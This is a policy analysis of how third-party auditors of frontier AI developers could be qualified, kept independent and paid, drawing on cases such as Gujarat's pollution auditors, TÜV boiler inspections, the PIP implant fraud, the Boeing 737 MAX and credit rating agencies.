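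| Design | What the overseer examines | Could it catch a poor test of a model? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation under the ISO system | The certifier's documents and staff, and some audits in progress | Only where experts have agreed on a test method | Under way for AI management systems |
| State designation, as in California's SB 813 | Applicants' qualifications and proposed methods | That depends on criteria the state has yet to write | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
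| Federal licence, as in the Great American AI Act | Qualifications first, audit results later | Yes, if the agency has enough experts | Discussion draft |
| Auditor of auditors | Finished audits and the evidence for them | Yes, if it can see the developer's records | Proposal for AI; in accounting since 2002 |

A government could combine these approaches. Accreditation is a cheap way to keep out firms that want to advise a developer and then certify it, and California's agency could require it before designating an auditor. For frontier models, though, the quality of the testing matters most, and only an overseer that examines actual audits can judge it. There would be so few of these audits that inspectors could review every one, which the accounting board could not do.

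### Why Britain started with people

The British government considered ways to improve the quality of AI auditors and decided that it was too early for most of them. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which employs an estimated 12,500 people. Assurance here covers every way of checking whether an AI system is trustworthy, from bias tests on recruitment software to advice on governance, and independent firms make up a fairly small part of the market. Customers have little basis for judging the quality of assurance providers. Some certificates of competence exist, but no UKAS-accredited organisation issues them.

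One of the three remedies the government compared was to certify the processes that auditors use, such as a bias audit. But best practice was still emerging, and a certificate might suggest agreement "where it does not exist". A certified process is also harder to update. The government pointed to a cybersecurity scheme in which approval took six months to a year on average and many firms dropped out because of the cost.

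It could have *firms* accredited, but their services varied too much for general requirements, and there were few standards to accredit them against.

The remaining option was for a professional body to certify or register *people*, as the UK Cyber Security Council does in cyber security. Even this looked premature, because nobody had settled which skills an AI auditor needs. The government therefore chose to begin with a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a survey of the information that auditors need from clients. It also promised £11 million for new assurance methods. Auditing may become the first speciality with its own professional certificate, because it is more mature than the rest of the assurance market.

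The order makes sense, because an accreditor can't check for competence that nobody has described, but it is slow. According to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*, the group that will do this work began in June 2026 with an initial term of one year. BCS, the professional body for computing, leads the group, whose members include UKAS and BSI. BSI says it will help build the skills framework. It also sells ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so it will help define the competence that customers look for when they choose a certifier. Its experience is useful, but the independent members should watch for requirements that happen to fit its existing staff.

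Britain's plan was not meant specifically to supply auditors for frontier developers. A code of ethics may discourage testers from overstating their results, but it won't help them find a model's hidden abilities.

### Who could audit a frontier developer?

Illinois will need such auditors in 2028. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) argue in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the state has described "a profession that does not exist". The Act requires auditors to be competent and independent, but no board admits or disciplines them. Both writers have a stake in who does the audits because they co-founded AIQA Global, which sells AI governance and assurance.

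They find that each group that might serve as auditors lacks something. Large accounting firms know how to check a company against a written framework and can hire technical staff, but they have not yet built expertise in frontier AI into their methods. Evaluation laboratories have that expertise, but they test models and don't usually certify compliance. Standards bodies write methods but don't act as auditors.

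The Act forbids a *financial* interest, so the column goes too far when it adds that the Act forbids the laboratories' research ties to developers. METR, for example, took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but it did get free use of the company's models, and lawyers could argue about whether that is a financial interest.

The column's historical examples are also less encouraging than it suggests. It says new technologies always follow the same sequence: somebody finds a way to measure the technology, a profession forms around the measurement, and the market comes to trust it. Underwriters Laboratories, founded in Chicago in 1894, could test whether an electrical product would start a fire. Nobody has an equivalent test of whether a model is safe, so by the column's account the profession may have to wait for one. The column's other example, the federal securities laws of 1933 and 1934,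 did establish independent auditing, but Congress still had to create the PCAOB almost 70 years later.

Probably a handful of organisations could do the job now, though no register lists them. METR, Apollo Research, Transluce, Goodfire and AVERI each have some of the necessary skills, but none has audited a whole company for misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social harm together.

The number of people needed may be smaller than this suggests. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff about 12 weeks, or 30 person-weeks. If each of those four kinds of risk took as much effort, an audit would need 120 person-weeks, and yearly audits of six developers would keep about 16 specialists busy. This is a rough minimum, since it leaves out managers, reviewers and time spent learning how a new company works. But even three times as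 many people would fit in one small firm. The shortage is of people who know frontier models well and have no ties to the companies that build them.

Auditors of AI models usually learned their skills at a developer or at one of the few organisations that test developers' models. Miles Brundage, who leads AVERI, and Beth Barnes, who founded METR, both used to work at OpenAI. Others have moved from testing organisations to developers. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had earlier worked at Britain's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. Nobody knows what share of auditors once worked for a company they might audit, because no public record lists auditors. California's registry could help from 2029 if the state asks auditors for their employment history.

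A former employee who becomes an auditor knows where the company keeps its incident files and which checks staff tend to skip, but may also own shares in the company or hope to go back. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose their financial relationships and to observe cooling-off periods when they move between AI companies and auditing. Two years, the ISO period for consultants, is long in this field. If the time horizons of the best models kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about a hundredfold in that time. A ban on holding shares, combined with a shorter wait and a rule against auditing one's own past work, would lose less expertise.

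### What the audit firms want from the White House

The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 without any such rules. Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. She asks for minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of conflicts and an independent review of each auditor's work.

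*I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a Federal News Network commentary from the audit firm A-LIGN, also calls for rules. It says a credible market would protect the public and keep auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't."

Both firms stand to gain. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance, and rules that favoured accreditation would send it customers and keep out cheaper rivals. But the firms are right about the gap, which anyone can confirm by reading the companies' December commitments. The remedy needs more care, because if the White House simply required accreditation, a firm like Schellman could qualify without having shown that it can find a dangerous capability, while METR might not qualify at all. Desai herself accepts that technical evaluators and assurance professionals know different things, and that neither background qualifies someone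 to assess every part of an AI system. As an example of combining the two kinds of expertise, she cites a new service that pairs an accountant's examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its AI agents, repeated every quarter.

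## Who pays the auditor, and what other industries show

Even a competent auditor may go easy on a client it wants to keep. The six companies in the White House accord are due to hire their own auditors, and developers in Illinois will choose theirs starting in 2028. Illinois and California's SB 813 both forbid fees that depend on the findings, but neither state stops a developer from switching auditors the year after a critical report.

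### When it pays to pass a bad client

An auditor has a financial incentive to pass a client that should fail if the future fees it would lose by failing the client exceed the penalty for getting caught multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Suppose an auditor earns $1 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five more years. A critical report would end the contract and cost the auditor $5 million. A favourable report would have a 10% chance of being exposed, which would cost the auditor $20 million in fines and lost business. The expected penalty is $2 million, so the auditor would be $3 million better off on average by being lenient. To remove this incentive, a government would have to raise the chance of exposure above 25% or the penalty above $50 million.

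A market with very few large clients makes this worse. Take two auditors that each earn $5 million a year, and suppose that exposure would put either of them out of business:

| | 100 clients paying $50,000 each | 2 clients paying $2.5 million each |
|---|---|---|
| Five years' fees lost by failing one client | $250,000 | $12.5 million |
| Five years' fees lost if caught | $25 million | $25 million |
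| Expected loss at a 10% chance of getting caught | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Does it pay to pass a bad client? | No | Yes |
| Chance of getting caught at which honesty starts to pay | 1% | 50% |

In this example, the chance in the last row equals the client's share of the auditor's income. For an auditor with six clients paying equal fees, it would be about 17%. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, so an auditor that specialises in them will depend heavily on each one. It will also have more trouble replacing a lost client than an accountant who works for shops and can find another fairly easily.

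An auditor has even more to lose by displeasing a client that also pays it for other work. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) points out that Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron while auditing its accounts. An AI auditor that also sold security advice to the developer it audited would have the same conflict of interest.

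The calculation leaves out conscience, which presumably keeps many auditors honest. But Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors who compete for a company's contracts can come to favour it without realising. A developer can also withhold access. METR took no payment for its study of Anthropic, but it can't do another unless Anthropic grants it access. Brundage and colleagues think assessors may feel pressure to avoid findings that would put their future access at risk. A legal right of access would ease that pressure, but changing who pays would not.

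### Gujarat's pollution auditors

The best evidence on whether changing auditors' terms makes them more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire an auditor every year to measure what they release into the air and water. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

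Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements, even though the existing rules looked strict. An auditor that filed a false report could lose its certification, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000.

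The experiment covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half of them carried on as before. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not replace it.
- They paid the auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year. This covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
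- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to remeasure 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit.
- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the rechecks got 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges also remeasured pollution at a sample of the plants that still chose their own auditors. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

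The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported higher pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting better firms.

Pollution also fell, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings normally vary). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limits hardly rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many were still over the limit. Duflo and colleagues link the larger cuts at these plants to the regulator's habit of saving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the experiment, about 10% of the plants had their water or electricity cut off at least once.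 Honest AI audits may change developers' behaviour much less if the worst consequence is a fine they can easily afford.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each would be weak alone. Higher pay without rechecks would leave auditors free to accept bribes. Rechecks without assignment would still let auditors win business through a reputation for leniency, and assigned auditors on low pay couldn't afford to do the work. There is some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped, because the pollution they reported jumped when that pay began, but no control group tested it separately.

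Rechecking an audit would be harder for AI, because two red teams may get very different results from the same model, while two engineers who sample the same pipe should get similar numbers. A second team could still check whether a developer ran the tests it reported, recount its incidents or repeat a sample of its scores. Repeating a search that found no dangerous ability would be less informative, since both teams might have missed the same thing.

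### Boiler owners who paid for their own inspections

In January 1865 a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in Mannheim, killing the attendant and seriously injuring four men. An inspector could have found the crack that caused it. But according to the German site Meile der Innovationen, Mannheim's state, Baden, had no boiler inspections, while Prussian officials had inspected boilers regularly since 1856.

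A year later, 22 Baden businessmen founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. According to Deutschlandmuseum's *Origin of the TÜV*, it did so well that state inspections ended. Similar associations spread across Germany and became the TÜVs ("technical inspection associations"). By 1900, 28 associations had 273 engineers for 89,000 boilers, about 326 per engineer. TÜV NORD's *From DÜV to TÜV* reports that accidents fell rapidly after the associations began inspecting. But TÜV NORD is a successor to these associations and has reason to present their record favorably, and better-built boilers may also have reduced accidents.

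Boiler owners paid for their own inspections here as well, yet the system seems to have worked. A brewer whose boiler exploded could lose his brewery, so he wanted to know if it had a crack. In Baden, the association also insured boilers, which gave it a financial reason to find faults. And each association had so many members that it could lose an owner who disliked the inspector's verdict without much harm.

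Frontier AI has few of these advantages. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital, most of the harm falls on people who never dealt with the developer. Only a few developers could share the cost of an inspection body, so each would be an important member. AI auditors are also still working out which faults to look for, whereas inspectors knew what a dangerous crack looked like.

### The implants with the wrong gel

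TÜV Rheinland grew out of a boiler association that 80 boiler operators formed in the Rhineland in 1877. It later certified medical devices, including silicone breast implants made by the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). PIP hired TÜV Rheinland to assess its quality system and examine the design file for the implants. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) maintains that the certifier's role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test finished products.

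From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a gel that was not in the approved design. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010. By then more than 400,000 women in 68 countries had received PIP implants, according to FDAnews' *French Court Overturns Ruling in Implant Suit*.

TÜV Rheinland, the certifier, could have noticed PIP's use of unapproved gel without testing any. According to France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP had deleted its purchases of the unapproved gel from its records but left the entries for the approved gel. Those entries showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV Rheinland's auditors checked the purchasing department during audits between 2004 and 2009.

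PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. The Aix-en-Provence appeal court concluded in *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) that the mismatch in the records called for surprise visits, which would have exposed the fraud.

TÜV Rheinland replies that PIP deceived it too, and the French criminal courts agreed that it was a victim of the fraud. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers have no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But they must act on evidence that a device might not comply, and the French judges held that a year without gel purchases was such evidence.

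Mezher (2017) writes in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the case "heavily influenced" the EU's revision of its medical device rules. Under the new regulation, certifiers must make an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

An auditor who certifies a developer to ISO/IEC 42001 checks how the company works, not whether its product is safe, much as TÜV Rheinland did with PIP. Computing records are a close counterpart to PIP's gel purchase records, and can reveal an undeclared training run even if every document about the declared projects is in order. Brundage and colleagues include surprise inspections only at AAL-4, the highest level of assurance. The PIP case suggests that simple ones, such as asking without notice to see last week's computing records, belong at much lower levels.

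The PIP case is an imperfect comparison for AI because a laboratory could have cut open an implant and identified the gel, while no laboratory can check a model's safety that directly. The case also doesn't show that TÜV Rheinland was lenient because PIP paid it. The French courts found that it had not been vigilant enough, but they did not fault its motives. An auditor paid by someone else could have made the same announced visits and missed the same problem.

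### Boeing's employees as the government's inspectors

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates part of its safety approval of aircraft to the manufacturers. At Boeing, employees called "authorized representatives" act on the agency's behalf to check whether designs meet FAA requirements. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes how this arrangement failed.

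The 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilot. It relied on one sensor at a time. In 2016 an authorized representative raised concerns inside Boeing, including what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly or received faulty sensor data. The representative did not tell the FAA, and Boeing did not fix the design adequately. Faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people.

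Boeing also influenced how closely the FAA looked by not classifying MCAS as safety-critical, a label that would have brought more scrutiny. At a 2013 meeting, one representative agreed with a plan to describe MCAS as part of an existing function so that Boeing could avoid stricter certification and extra pilot training. Boeing also knew that one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated in a simulator, while federal guidelines assume that pilots respond within four.

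The FAA, the public regulator, also did poorly. The committee's staff found several cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts and sided with Boeing. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 34% of those who answered said that fear of retribution was one reason employees did not report safety issues.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the rules. Good Morning America quoted the committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, as saying, "The problem is it was compliant and not safe, and people died." In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA and gives the agency more control over which of their employees may act on its behalf.

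The Boeing case shows what can happen when a company decides which changes outsiders should examine. Boeing had a reason to present MCAS as nothing new, and a developer with a deadline has the same reason to call a new model "similarly safe or safer" and so skip outside tests under the EU's Code of Practice. The case is not direct evidence against private auditing, because Boeing's representatives resemble a developer's in-house testers more than outside auditors.

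The representative's unreported concerns suggest another safeguard, which is to require auditors to report serious dangers directly to the government. In Illinois, the developer redacts the audit before sending the state a copy.

### Ratings that the seller paid for

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks turned large pools of mortgages into bonds and paid credit rating agencies to judge how likely the bonds were to default. The agencies gave many of the bonds top ratings, using models that underestimated how many borrowers would stop paying at once if house prices fell nationwide. When prices did fall, the agencies had to downgrade huge numbers of bonds that investors had bought as safe.

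Bad models explain part of this, but Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that point to the influence of clients. One examined a single agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bonds backed by pools of loans or other bonds. The team that monitored existing ratings judged these bonds more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings, and the gap between their judgements predicted later downgrades. The agency could apparently have issued more accurate ratings than it did.

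The other study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, as expected from the calculation at the start of this section.

Even after the reforms that followed the crisis, issuers still generally choose and pay their rating agency. In 2008 New York's attorney general got the agencies to agree to charge for their ratings upfront, which made it harder for a bank to collect several opinions and pay only for the most favorable. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to certain bonds, but the final law only ordered a study of the idea.

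Of these industries, credit rating had the market most like the one for AI audits. A few large banks gave repeat business to a few agencies, and the worst losses were rare but happened at the same time. Many investors also needed high ratings to satisfy their regulators, whether or not they believed the ratings. A developer that needed a certificate to sell to the government would likewise have little reason to choose a strict auditor. But the rating agencies had rated ordinary company bonds for decades, so outsiders could compare those ratings with actual defaults. AI auditors have no such record, and for catastrophic risks they could build one only if catastrophes happened.

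### Other ways to pay for an AI audit

Brundage and colleagues list several alternatives to payment by the audited company but recommend none of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work. The main proposals change different parts of the auditor's calculation:

| Remedy | Who chooses the auditor? | Who pays? | Effect on the auditor's calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | The developer, unless the law says otherwise | All developers, by law | Little, as long as the developer still chooses |
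| Pooled fund | The fund | Developers, jointly | One client can no longer take its fees elsewhere |
| Assignment by a regulator | The regulator | The developer or a fund | A client can't replace a critical auditor |
| Insurer payment | The insurer | The insurer, out of premiums | The auditor's customer wants to know about risks it would have to cover |
| Rotation | The developer, but not the same auditor for long | The developer | Fewer years of future fees to lose |
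| Auditor liability | The developer | The developer | A larger penalty for careless or dishonest work |

#### Levies and pooled funds

Koivula and Tlaie propose a fund, run by an independent nonprofit, that would select and pay the assessors. Each leading company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at $10 million to $50 million per company. The true figure could be lower, because the estimate uses the companies' entire capital spending, but the fund would need far less. At $1 million each, the lowest figure Brundage and colleagues give for an AAL-2 audit, audits of six developers would cost $7.2 million a year, including an extra fifth for rechecks. That is less than the low estimate for one company's contribution.

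Keeping the companies contributing is the harder problem. Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to bring the founding members together and provide the initial funding itself. But any company that disliked its assessor's findings could stop contributing, and with so few contributors, the others would notice the loss. Multi-year commitments would reduce this risk a little.

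A compulsory levy would prevent this, but it needs a law. Capital spending is a poor basis for the levy, because a developer that rents its chips may have little of it. A levy based on revenue or training compute would be harder to avoid. But a levy does little for independence if each developer still picks its own auditor and the levy pays whichever one it picks.

#### Assignment by a regulator

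Assigning auditors to developers has the best evidence behind it, though that evidence is for the Gujarat package as a whole. Assignment works only if the audit is compulsory, since a developer in a voluntary scheme could drop out if it didn't like its auditor. Illinois could add assignment to its audit rule, but California couldn't usefully add it to SB 813 without first requiring audits.

Developers would object that the regulator might send someone who lacks the right expertise or also works for a rival. A regulator could choose auditors to favour or punish a company, and the FAA's record shows that officials can side with the industry they oversee. Picking auditors at random from a qualified list would limit this, especially if a developer could reject a name only by documenting a conflict of interest. The list for frontier AI might have only three or four names, but even then auditors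 would no longer depend on developers for their contracts.

#### Rotation

Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to stop working for a company after a set period, as listed companies in the United Kingdom have to change auditors. Gujarat's experience is a reason not to rely on this. Auditors there were already limited to three years with a plant when they were reporting that 93% of plants met the standard for particles. An auditor that must leave one plant still wants the next to hire it, and a reputation for leniency makes that more likely.

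Rotation also wastes what auditors learn about a company, since an auditor may need most of its first year to understand how a frontier developer works. With only a few qualified firms, auditors would soon return to companies they had audited before. Three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors when Congress was writing its 2002 reforms, but Congress left it out.

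#### Payment by insurers

An insurer that would have to pay for an accident wants to learn about problems beforehand, as the Baden boiler association did. But the policy caps the insurer's losses, so it would focus less on the largest catastrophes. Koivula and Tlaie add that AI accidents could affect many countries at once, which makes them harder to insure than car crashes. They also say that the law must make developers clearly responsible for harm before insurance can influence them much.

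Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies, and to require explicit AI cover from frontier developers that sell to the state. An insurer might also keep an audit to itself and raise the premium. That would give the developer a reason to improve, but the public would not learn what the audit found.

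#### Making auditors liable

Auditor liability raises the penalty directly, by letting victims sue an auditor whose careless work contributed to their harm. In the PIP litigation, the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence accepted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total. The law firm CMS's *French PIP/TÜV decision* interprets a French ruling in the case to mean that certifiers can owe a duty to patients and distributors as well as to the manufacturer that hired them. A manufacturer's fraud may be no defence if a thorough inspection would have uncovered it.

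The litigation also shows that this remedy is slow and unpredictable. In 2023, 13 years after the fraud came to light, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but sent the question of damages to another appeal court, in Lyon. The lower court had held the certifier responsible for implants sold since 2001, before PIP began using the unapproved gel. In two further 2024 rulings, French judges held that the certifier could be liable for failing to make unannounced or evidence-based inspections, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*. By contrast, TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023) reports more than 240 German decisions dismissing claims against the company.

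Liability would also affect AI auditors differently, because most are tiny compared with TÜV Rheinland. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that Apollo Research had 15 to 20 staff. A firm of that size could not pay the damages from a disaster, so a potential billion-dollar judgment would deter it no more than one just large enough to bankrupt it. It might respond by refusing the riskiest clients, or by writing reports too cautious for anyone to rely on.

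A legislature could require auditors to carry insurance, cap the damages they owe and hold them liable only for negligence. Courts would then need to know what a careful AI audit includes. In the PIP case, judges could point to a purchasing ledger that the auditors should have compared with production. An AI auditor that overlooked a hidden training run in the computing records could be faulted on much the same grounds. An auditor whose red team failed to draw out a dangerous ability would be harder to judge, because there is no agreed standard for how hard the team should have tried.
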